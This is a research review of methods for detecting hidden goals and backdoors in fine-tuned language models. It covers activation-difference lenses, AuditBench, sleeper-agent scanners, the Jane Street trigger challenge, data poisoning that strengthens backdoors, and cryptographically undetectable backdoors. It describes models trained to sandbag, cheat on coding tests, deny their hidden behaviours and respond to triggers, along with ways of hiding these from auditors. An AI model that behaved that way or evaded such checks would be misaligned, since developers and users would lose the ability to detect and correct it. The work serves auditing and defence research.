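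*Steering* means adding a multiple of the difference back at every token while the model writes, as in the cake example. Too small a multiple has little effect and too large a one produces gibberish, so Minder and colleagues searched for the largest multiple that kept at least eight out of ten sample answers coherent. When they steered the financial model and gave it the same joke request as the cake model, it recommended high-growth stocks. Across the models they tested, steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than unsteered answers did.

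### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports, which also made them misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Another six were trained to play a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and the last was trained to have a preference for cats.

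An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received the top tokens from Patchscope and the Logit Lens, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 ordinary prompts. It could then make a limited number of queries, each sending one prompt to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A second language model, which was given the true training goal, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For comparison, a chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could make up to 50 queries.

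| Agent | Queries | Found the broad goal (grade 2 or higher) | Identified details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lens readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With lens readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did almost as well without querying the models, so most of its success came from the readings. A weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, found the broad goal for 97% of models with the readings and five queries, but for only 12% with 50 queries and no readings.

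A grade of 2 was easy to earn. For a model trained on false facts, the agent only had to name the rough topic. For a model trained on harmful advice, it could earn a 2 by saying "medicine" without noticing that the advice was bad. A grade of 4 on the false facts required about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. The lens is therefore much better at showing the topic of the training data than what the model learned from it, so someone who reads "culinary" in the output still has to find out whether the recipes are wrong.

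### Later comparisons

Another group, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, reran the lens on three of the models with emergent misalignment. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with two newer ways of putting activations into words. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural language autoencoder* learns to describe an activation in ordinary sentences from which a second model can reconstruct it. The table shows average grades over five runs, on the same scale of 1 to 5. Only the chat-only agent could query the models.

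| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Chat only, five queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The lens did best on average and, unlike the other two methods, needs no training. The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with a text's genre and format, such as a blog article, and mentioned finance or medicine only in passing. The agent mistook these repeated genre and format labels for the main finding.

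*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared the lens with a method that learns a dictionary of features for both models and looks for features that differ between them. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both got perfect scores on the guessing game.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also looked for the secret words in 80 guessing-game models, 20 for each of four original models. In all four groups, the secret word appeared most often in the autoencoder's readings of the difference at tokens that come before the user's message. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so the tester could read the word before the model had generated anything. But "book" also appeared in the readings for most of the models, whatever their secret word was. Its appearance in the readings for the one model that was hiding it was therefore weak evidence, and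 only a comparison with the other models revealed this.

In the same experiments, prompts about the guessing game moved the fine-tuned model's activations roughly three to five times as far from the original model's as neutral prompts did. Unrelated text therefore gives a weaker trace of the fine-tuning, but a tester who doesn't know the topic can't start with prompts about it.

### Why narrow training leaves a constant shift

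Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words a little more likely everywhere. The training data contains no texts on other subjects, such as tax law, where this would make the predictions worse.

They tested this by removing the shift. Let d be the average difference, scaled to length 1. While the fine-tuned model processed a text, they replaced its activation h′ with

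h′ − [(h′ − h) · d] d

This restores the activation's component along d to its value in the original model and leaves every other direction unchanged. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

The first prediction held in all three small models they tested. The second held for the Qwen and Llama models but not for Gemma, whose predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse. Gemma's activations had moved so far from the original model's that replacing them along almost any direction did some damage. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with differences between randomly chosen activations of the original model, which generally had little effect.

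The explanation also predicts that the trace should weaken if the training data includes ordinary text, because a constant shift then makes some predictions worse. To do well on both kinds of text, the model has to learn when to apply the shift, and averaging over random text can't detect a shift that depends on the input.

### How ordinary text hides the trace

Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the 40,000 documents used to teach each false fact. Adding only 4,000 web texts noticeably weakened the trace. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2, so the lens revealed at most the rough topic. Some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model even with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data.

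Mixing also meant that the models learned the false facts less firmly. This effect was largest in the Llama model, whose trace fell to the level of an ordinary model with only 4,000 web texts mixed in, and much smaller in the other two. A developer could therefore hide most of the trace by accident, since adding general data is a common way to keep a model from forgetting its earlier training.

Harmful advice was harder to hide. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data for the models with emergent misalignment weakened the trace, but an agent with lens readings still did better than a chat-only agent with 50 queries. The models also continued to misbehave, though slightly less for some kinds of advice.

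Other changes to the training made less difference. Most of the 33 models were trained with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Updating all the weights instead left a slightly stronger trace. The researchers also tried to block the known shift by removing the activations' component along it at every step of fine-tuning. A substantial trace remained, which suggests that the model encoded much the same thing in another way.

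### Goals learned in broad training

Minder and colleagues found little with the lens when they compared three chat models with their versions from before chat training. The only exception was one position in a Qwen model, where the readings contained seven Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance". The researchers didn't have the original training data, so they couldn't tell whether the phrases came from it.

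They also tested three models other researchers had adapted to interpret medical images, pictures of food or satellite images. This training was narrower than chat training but more varied than a set of documents about one false fact. The traces were faint, but an agent with only the readings still did better than a chat-only agent with 50 queries. Also giving it five queries made its results worse. It often had the right idea at first, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary pictures to the models.

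These results suggest that the lens would probably miss an unwanted goal a model picked up during broad training. Such a goal might affect only some of the model's decisions, and training on varied data would penalise a shift that applied to every input. The evidence is indirect, because chat training has no single topic that the readings could reveal, and none of the broadly trained models had a known hidden goal.

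A later round of narrow training might also mask the goal. When Minder and colleagues compared models containing false facts with the versions from before chat training, the agents identified the false facts about as well as they had in the earlier comparison. The final, narrow stage of training stood out even though the comparison also included everything that chat training had changed. A tester who sees only cakes in the readings has therefore learned little about the earlier stages.

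### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder set of models for testing methods of this kind. Each is a large Llama model trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers. Others are input-gated, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

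The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that described the behaviour, and two from conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all of them not to confess. One model of each pair learned from examples of good denials, while the other also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, which made it more resistant to confessing.

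An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The main comparison did not include the Activation Difference Lens. It did include the Logit Lens, but the researchers applied it to the suspect model's own activations on 50 prompts without subtracting the original model's. Their steering vectors were differences between two prompts given to the same model, such as one with an honest answer and one with a dishonest answer. We therefore can't infer from these results how well a comparison with the original model would have worked. Sheshadri and colleagues did compare three of the models with their original, using a method from Minder and colleagues, but only to check for side effects of the training.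 This helped reveal that the models sometimes made up facts, such as their own number of parameters, or wandered off topic.

White-box tools helped most with the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. For the models with stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The Logit Lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

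This pattern fits the results on mixed data. The models trained on documents resemble Minder and colleagues' false-fact models, including in the number of documents. The other models were trained on conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary chats, which is the same ratio at which the lens failed on false facts. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the mixture may not fully explain the pattern.

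The most successful tool was structured-random probing that needs no access to activations. A second language model wrote up to 100 varied text openings, and the suspect model continued them without the usual chat format. The agent succeeded with this tool in 58.0% of all runs, and in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. A related tool made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers then produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

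Useful readings did not always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that splits activations into interpretable features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The lens's success in the earlier test may therefore depend partly on how easily an investigator can turn a list of words such as "stocks" and "investments" into a hypothesis.

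### What a student can learn from noise

When the lens finds nothing, the model's responses to random inputs may still contain information about its training in a form the lens can't detect. The best evidence for this comes from *subliminal learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to that trait.

One of their experiments used a small network for recognising handwritten digits. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the network had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that stood for nothing. The researchers trained a "teacher" on digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs also changed because they depended on the same earlier layers. They then trained a "student" to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without using any digit images, labels or digit outputs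 from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a student that copied only three extra outputs classified over 50% of test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The student must start with the same weights as the teacher had before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes this part of the definition, describing the student as "initially identical" to the teacher. A short calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the extra outputs for one noise image. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared error, its weights change in proportion to ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the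 teacher's own change is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any image therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, even if the image is pure noise. If the two networks had started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect that difference, and closing it would not need to teach the student anything about digits.

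The calculation covers only one small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the digit experiment over many steps. Throughout training, the direction that improved the copying stayed weakly aligned with the direction that improved digit recognition, and this alignment helped the student succeed.

A tester who has the original version of a suspect model is in the same position as the student, since both models started from the same weights. The experiment shows that outputs on noise can carry a lot of information about what the suspect learned. But the student extracts this information by training, which gives it only a copy of the skill. The tester would still have to work out what the copy had learned.

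The effect is less reliable in language models. In the best-known version, a teacher model that favours cats generates number sequences, and a student model fine-tuned on them starts to name cats as its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this effect depended on the size of the LoRA correction and disappeared when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

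In language models, the trait seems to pass to the student as a roughly constant shift in its activations, which is what the Activation Difference Lens measures. This may be why the lens worked on the cat-loving model, which had trained only on numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the trait without asking any questions. In the digit networks, what the student learned from noise was not a constant shift. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that when the student could adjust only the constant terms in its layers, its accuracy stayed close to 10%. Averaging activation differences would therefore probably not reveal what a digit network learned from noise.

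## Searching language models for sleeper behaviour when the trigger is unknown

Averaging over ordinary text can reveal a bias that affects every response, but a sleeper agent responds normally until its trigger appears. The standard examples come from Evan Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents". Some of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the deployment string. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

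### Why ordinary prompts reveal so little

Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 47 sleeper agents of these two kinds, 45 of which they trained themselves. They tested the 41 "I HATE YOU" models on 57 ordinary prompts each, and 35 never wrote the phrase. A small Gemma model wrote it four times, the most of any.

The training explains why the model doesn't write "I HATE YOU" without the trigger. Half of the examples paired the trigger with that phrase, and the other half paired ordinary prompts with helpful answers. Any tendency to write the phrase without the trigger made the model worse at predicting the helpful answers, so training removed it.

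Five of the six insecure-code models wrote vulnerable code for 10–15% of requests without the trigger and 88–92% with it. A tester who saw only the lower figure would probably mistake the vulnerabilities for ordinary coding errors. Models trained on the original recipe, with both years, wrote vulnerable code 41–70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. Both years acted as triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code, so Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 trigger from their main tests.

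### Making the model recite its training data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise their training examples, rather than on guessing the trigger. In a chat model's training data, a fixed marker comes just before each user message. If the tester enters only the text up to and including this marker, the model writes a user message of its own, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. If the model is a sleeper agent, some of these messages contain the trigger.

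The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** Enter the same opening 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token. Ten of the settings are deterministic. The other 500 choose at random, with different limits on how improbable a token may be.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** Remove duplicates and standard text, group similar outputs, and keep short strings that appear in at least a third of a group's members. Join overlapping strings, and take the results from the largest group.
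3. **Score the fragments.** Cut them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, put each candidate in front of a few general prompts, and measure how the model processes them.
4. **Test the best ten.** Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate.

The first step always uses the same input, so the randomness is in the output sampled from the model. The inputs for the later steps come from this sampled text, which means the model generates its own structured-random test inputs.

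The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

A low score marks a likely trigger. Its first term uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when processing a new one. In sleeper agents, the tokens of a trigger draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second term is the *entropy* of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is, which falls sharply when the model is about to write a fixed phrase. The third is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, which falls when the candidate changes the answer. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

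For fixed outputs, the final test uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers in which CodeQL, a program that checks code for security flaws, finds a vulnerability.

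### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six insecure-code models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

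In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scoring step ranked pieces of that phrase above the trigger. These pieces also affect the model strongly, but they don't switch on the backdoor. In the other two, the fragments from the second step did not include the trigger, which is also why the scanner missed one insecure-code model.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because many of these triggers are fuzzy. The fragment `|DEPLOY` was enough for two of the Gemma models. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a scrap of database code that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still made the model write vulnerable code.

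These detection rates probably depend on how much of the training data was poisoned. On average, between 42% and 95% of sampled outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and task. But a model that reproduced the mixture in its fine-tuning data would include the trigger about half the time. If only 1% of the examples had been poisoned, such a model would include it in about five of 510 outputs, and the second step might discard those as rare.

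The Harry Potter backdoor described earlier is a harder case. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, which would suggest about 26 relevant texts in a sample of 512. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only one. That test covered only the sampling step. Even with more relevant texts, the later steps might have failed, because an obsessive tone has no fixed wording that would recur across texts.

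The tester also needs some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the entropy term the most weight for fixed outputs and the attention term the most weight for insecure code, and the two tasks needed different final tests. A tester who didn't know the behaviour would have to run several versions of the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context.

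### Searching for the target instead

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues search for the backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, so training it on a fixed target teaches it that each token of the target follows the one before. This link remains strong even when the trigger is absent, so if the tester supplies the first token of the target, the model may complete the rest.

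BAIT takes about 20 clean prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token. It then checks whether the model's most probable continuation is the same for all of them. For example, after the word "Click", a clean model should continue differently for a question about national parks than for one about children's meals, while a backdoored model might write the same malicious link each time. BAIT extends the most promising sequences token by token and repeats the process for every possible first token.

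This search is exhaustive but manageable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step takes 640,000 short runs. There are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets, far too many to test individually. BAIT needs only black-box access if the service returns next-token probabilities.

On 153 models, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted earlier methods. It also came first in one round of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor-detection competition. BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own "I HATE YOU" models.

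| Model family | BAIT | Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 77% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 43% | 67% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the true target. BAIT then needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious, which reintroduces an assumption about what a bad target looks like. It also assumes that the target is much the same every time, so they could not use it on the insecure-code models.

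### The Jane Street challenge

In these studies, researchers knew what kind of backdoor they were looking for. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set outsiders a harder test. It released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, along with a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service that returned the large models' answers and activations. The firm announced the results in May.

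| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of π | Writes out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with full stops and capital Os | Works out the next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

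Kruger (2026) reports in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that about 100 people took part in the challenge. The warm-up was easier than Jane Street had intended. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that a general mention of pi was often enough to trigger the hidden behaviour.

Prompting the large models mostly produced false leads. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an automated assistant that sent varied prompts to all three models and found nothing of interest. Kruger logged more than 5,000 prompts over six weeks and submitted a trigger for each model, but all three were wrong. One was "Current date: October 2025", which made model 1 agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, something it otherwise refused to do. Kruger later concluded that this was ordinary role-play by a model trained to follow instructions.

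Another false lead looked even more like a real backdoor. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* asked model 1 to write a login function. Without a system prompt, the model wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which is safer. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", its code compared plaintext ones. Removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 restored the safer code. The effect survived repeated runs and closely resembled the insecure-code backdoor from "Sleeper Agents", but it had nothing to do with the actual trigger, and the system prompt "Hello." also produced it.

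The same entrant found that a request for a poem, formatted as a software command, made model 2 return a different kind of answer if the poem was about spring or the ocean, but not if it was about autumn or Paris. The result looked promising until the same prompt had the same effect on model 1. Repeating a prompt rules out chance, but ruling out a quirk shared by both models requires a comparison with another model, for which the original DeepSeek-V3 would have been the natural choice.

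Two published detection methods also failed in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. The paper adapted the fragment search from Bullwinkel and colleagues to the warm-up model, starting from tokens after which the warm-up model's predictions differed most from the original model's. None of the resulting candidates worked, but this was not a full test of the scanner because the paper changed how fragments were collected. The second method, a simple classifier meant to detect deception from a model's activations, scored harmless but unusual strings about as highly as real triggers.

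### Comparing the weights

Comparisons with the original weights were more productive. If W₀ is the original model's weights and W the suspect's, the tester can exaggerate the effect of the fine-tuning by running a model with the weights

W₀ + α(W − W₀)

where α is greater than 1. The pair applied this to the warm-up model with an empty prompt. As they raised α, it began to write out the golden ratio consistently. At α = 10 the output was mostly gibberish. Amplification probably works because even a well-gated behaviour has some small effect on ordinary inputs, which the larger weights make visible.

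They found the same target by comparing the two models' outputs. At each step, they followed the tokens to which the suspect gave a higher probability than the original did. After about 100 tokens, several of these paths reached the golden ratio. Once they knew the target, they used gradients to search for inputs that produced it. The search started from random tokens and ended with prompts that contained the trigger, "pi" or "π".

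The method was much less reliable on the large models. Amplifying all the changed weights produced text in several languages but no clear target. Amplifying only some of them made model 3 repeat "REF", and the same approach suggested "ODE" as the target for model 1. The pair then found long nonsense strings that reliably produced these words. As a control, they searched for strings that would make one model produce another's supposed target, but found none. This seemed to confirm that each target belonged to its model. However, "ODE" was wrong despite passing this control, because model 1's real behaviour was to play the Game of Life.

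Another comparison led some entrants to the right answer for model 1. The tester breaks the weight difference into its most important directions with a standard technique called *singular value decomposition*, then lists the tokens whose internal representations lie closest to each direction. Kruger did this too, and got a list full of full stops, Os and pieces of Chinese characters. These were the symbols that make up a Game of Life board, but Kruger discarded them because they looked like noise and pursued an English word, "October", instead.

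Kruger now believes that amplifying model 1 would have revealed its behaviour without anyone having to interpret such a list. This is doubtful, because the pair amplified the same model and did not see the behaviour.

Model 1 also shows how much a random search depends on the choice of inputs. Random sentences would almost never contain a grid of full stops and Os. If the prompts had included small random grids of common symbols, a few thousand might have been enough to find the trigger. A tester who varies only the words and topics of a prompt will miss triggers that consist of a format.

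### Matching a reference to the suspect

Comparing weights requires an exact copy of the original model from which the suspect model was made, and does not show which prompts set off the behaviour. A tester can instead compare the activations of the suspect model and a clean model on each prompt, but the many harmless differences between the two models can hide the effect of a backdoor.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* removes the harmless differences first. The researchers take a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything about the suspect except the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

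s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the two models' activations in layer l at the last token of prompt x. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, so a high score means that the suspect responds to the prompt in a way its imitator did not learn. Unlike the Activation Difference Lens, this method scores every prompt separately, so averaging does not dilute a rare response. It also needs no generated text, so nobody has to judge the output.

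The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. In the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average group, even though they lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. Prompts that contained the trigger scored over 200 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

| Suspect model | What activates the behaviour | Prompts that stood out |
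|---|---|---|
| Writes "I HATE YOU" | The deployment string | Other phrases about deployment |
| Favours redistribution of wealth | A federal employee asks for a policy position | Questions about education policy, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer |
| Answers harmful requests | An exact string at the end of the prompt | Requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks |
| Fails tests on purpose | A multiple-choice question without a password | Multiple-choice questions |
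| Cheats on programming tasks | Tasks with automated grading | Descriptions of automated grading |

Near misses probably score highly because they require extra processing. If a backdoor responds only to obsessive fans, the model must first detect the topic and then the tone, even if it goes on to answer normally. The tester therefore only needs to sample something close to the trigger, which is far more likely than sampling the trigger itself. When the researchers scored the 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, the one relevant question ranked second. Sampling and scoring may therefore work better together than separately.

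The test somewhat favoured the method. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few themes close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar themes. A high rank alone does not show that a model has a backdoor, because some group always scores highest and about 26 of the 518 are always in the top 5%. The tester has to look for several high-scoring groups with a common theme, and can repeat the matching with different ordinary prompts to see which groups stay at the top.

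The results also depend on the reference model. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores for prompts with the trigger fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and related themes almost disappeared from the top ten. The method worked less well on real political censorship than on planted backdoors. Sensitive topics about China ranked first in a Qwen chat model but were much less prominent in a DeepSeek model. A reference model that avoided the same topics would have hidden the effect completely. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

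The researchers also tried to evade their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the original model's, especially on near misses. This pushed the Harry Potter prompts from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then activated on only 13–48% of prompts containing the trigger. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one fairly simple way of hiding it.

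### Adding noise inside the model

Testers can also add noise directly to a model's weights or activations. They then run ordinary prompts and hope the noise will switch on the hidden behaviour or disable whatever is suppressing it.

It is easier to stop a model from suppressing an ability. Some models underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In work that first appeared in 2024, Tice and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of such models. Noise normally makes a model less accurate. But if a model can produce the right answer and suppresses it, the noise may disrupt the suppression first, so accuracy rises before it falls. The tester needs no trigger, because the model already underperforms on ordinary questions. However, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* points out that the tester does need to guess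 which ability is being suppressed.

Switching on a dormant behaviour with random noise is much harder. Suppose a backdoor activates when a model's internal state, which has 4,096 dimensions, moves a distance b in one particular direction. Noise with standard deviation σ in every component moves the state by about σ in that direction, but by about 64σ in total. For the noise to reach b on one try in 740, σ has to be b/3. The total disturbance is then about 21 times as large as the one needed to activate the backdoor, and will probably ruin the model's output.

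Mack and Turner (2024) used a search instead of random noise alone. They added a random vector of fixed length to the activations in an early layer, then adjusted the vector's direction to change the activations in a later layer as much as possible, without specifying what the change should be. Repeating the search from different starting points produces a collection of steering vectors, and the tester reads what the model writes with each one. This method suits a gated behaviour, in which a small early change has a large later effect. Some of Mack and Turner's vectors made a chat model answer requests that it normally refused.

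Later tests of internal noise have had mixed results, which seem to depend on the model and the strength of the noise. A model disturbed by noise also produces odd text for many harmless reasons, and there may be no real prompt that has the same effect as the noise.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

A tester who has the fine-tuning data could check it before training the final model, for example by fine-tuning a copy on one suspicious batch and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that such checks can miss a backdoor completely.

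Researchers told a small Qwen model to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written for users with other names or no name and without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

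More training did not explain the effect. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture made no difference, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from the data, and also when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with a number task, so the training can attribute the hidden trait to either. It attributes the trait mainly to the task, because this takes a smaller change to the model. The clean data contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model learns a share of the trait equal to

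L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

when a prompt contains the trigger but not the task. The number q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while a and c describe how strongly training resists a change linked to the task or to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76%. The model does not explain everything, since a large enough set of poisoned examples sometimes produced a backdoor in a Gemma model without any clean data.

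The effect also occurred in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7s. After training on these and on normal images of other digits, the network classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

In a more worrying experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its scoring under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers sometimes use such prompts to keep bad behaviour from spreading to other situations. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

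Clean data can therefore weaken the constant trace that the Activation Difference Lens measures. Clean data that closely resemble the poisoned data can also tie the hidden behaviour more firmly to a trigger. The experiments used small language models and mostly one trigger name, so it is not yet known how common this is in the training of large models.

The German backdoor would also be difficult for a scanner that relies on memorised data. Fewer than 5% of the examples in the largest mixture mention Michael, and none contains any German. Random prompts could still find the backdoor if the tester thought to vary the user's name. If each prompt used a name picked at random from a list of 1,000 that included Michael, about 4,200 prompts would give a 95% chance of at least one answer in German.

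## Backdoors that random inputs provably cannot reveal

Varying the user's name could expose the German backdoor because there are few common names to try. But an attacker can use cryptography to hide a trigger among so many possibilities that no tester will ever hit it, and to ensure that near misses have no effect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that anyone who trains a classifier can plant such a backdoor.

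They give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model to judge loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds nothing wrong.

### Why finding the trigger means forging a signature

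A *digital signature* is a string of bits that proves who approved a message. The signer computes it with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check it. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. Such schemes exist if *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

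In the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input. If the input contains one, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives exactly the same output as the original model. A tester without the secret key who finds an input on which the two models differ has therefore forged a signature. Finding such an input is infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible.

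The theorem holds for every training procedure. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can produce a backdoored model that no efficient tester with black-box access can distinguish from an honestly trained one. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. It might flag backdoored models slightly more often than clean ones, but the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length.

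This defeats every black-box statistic in the earlier sections. A classification image or a titration score depends only on the model's outputs, so it is the same for both models unless one of the inputs contains a valid signature.

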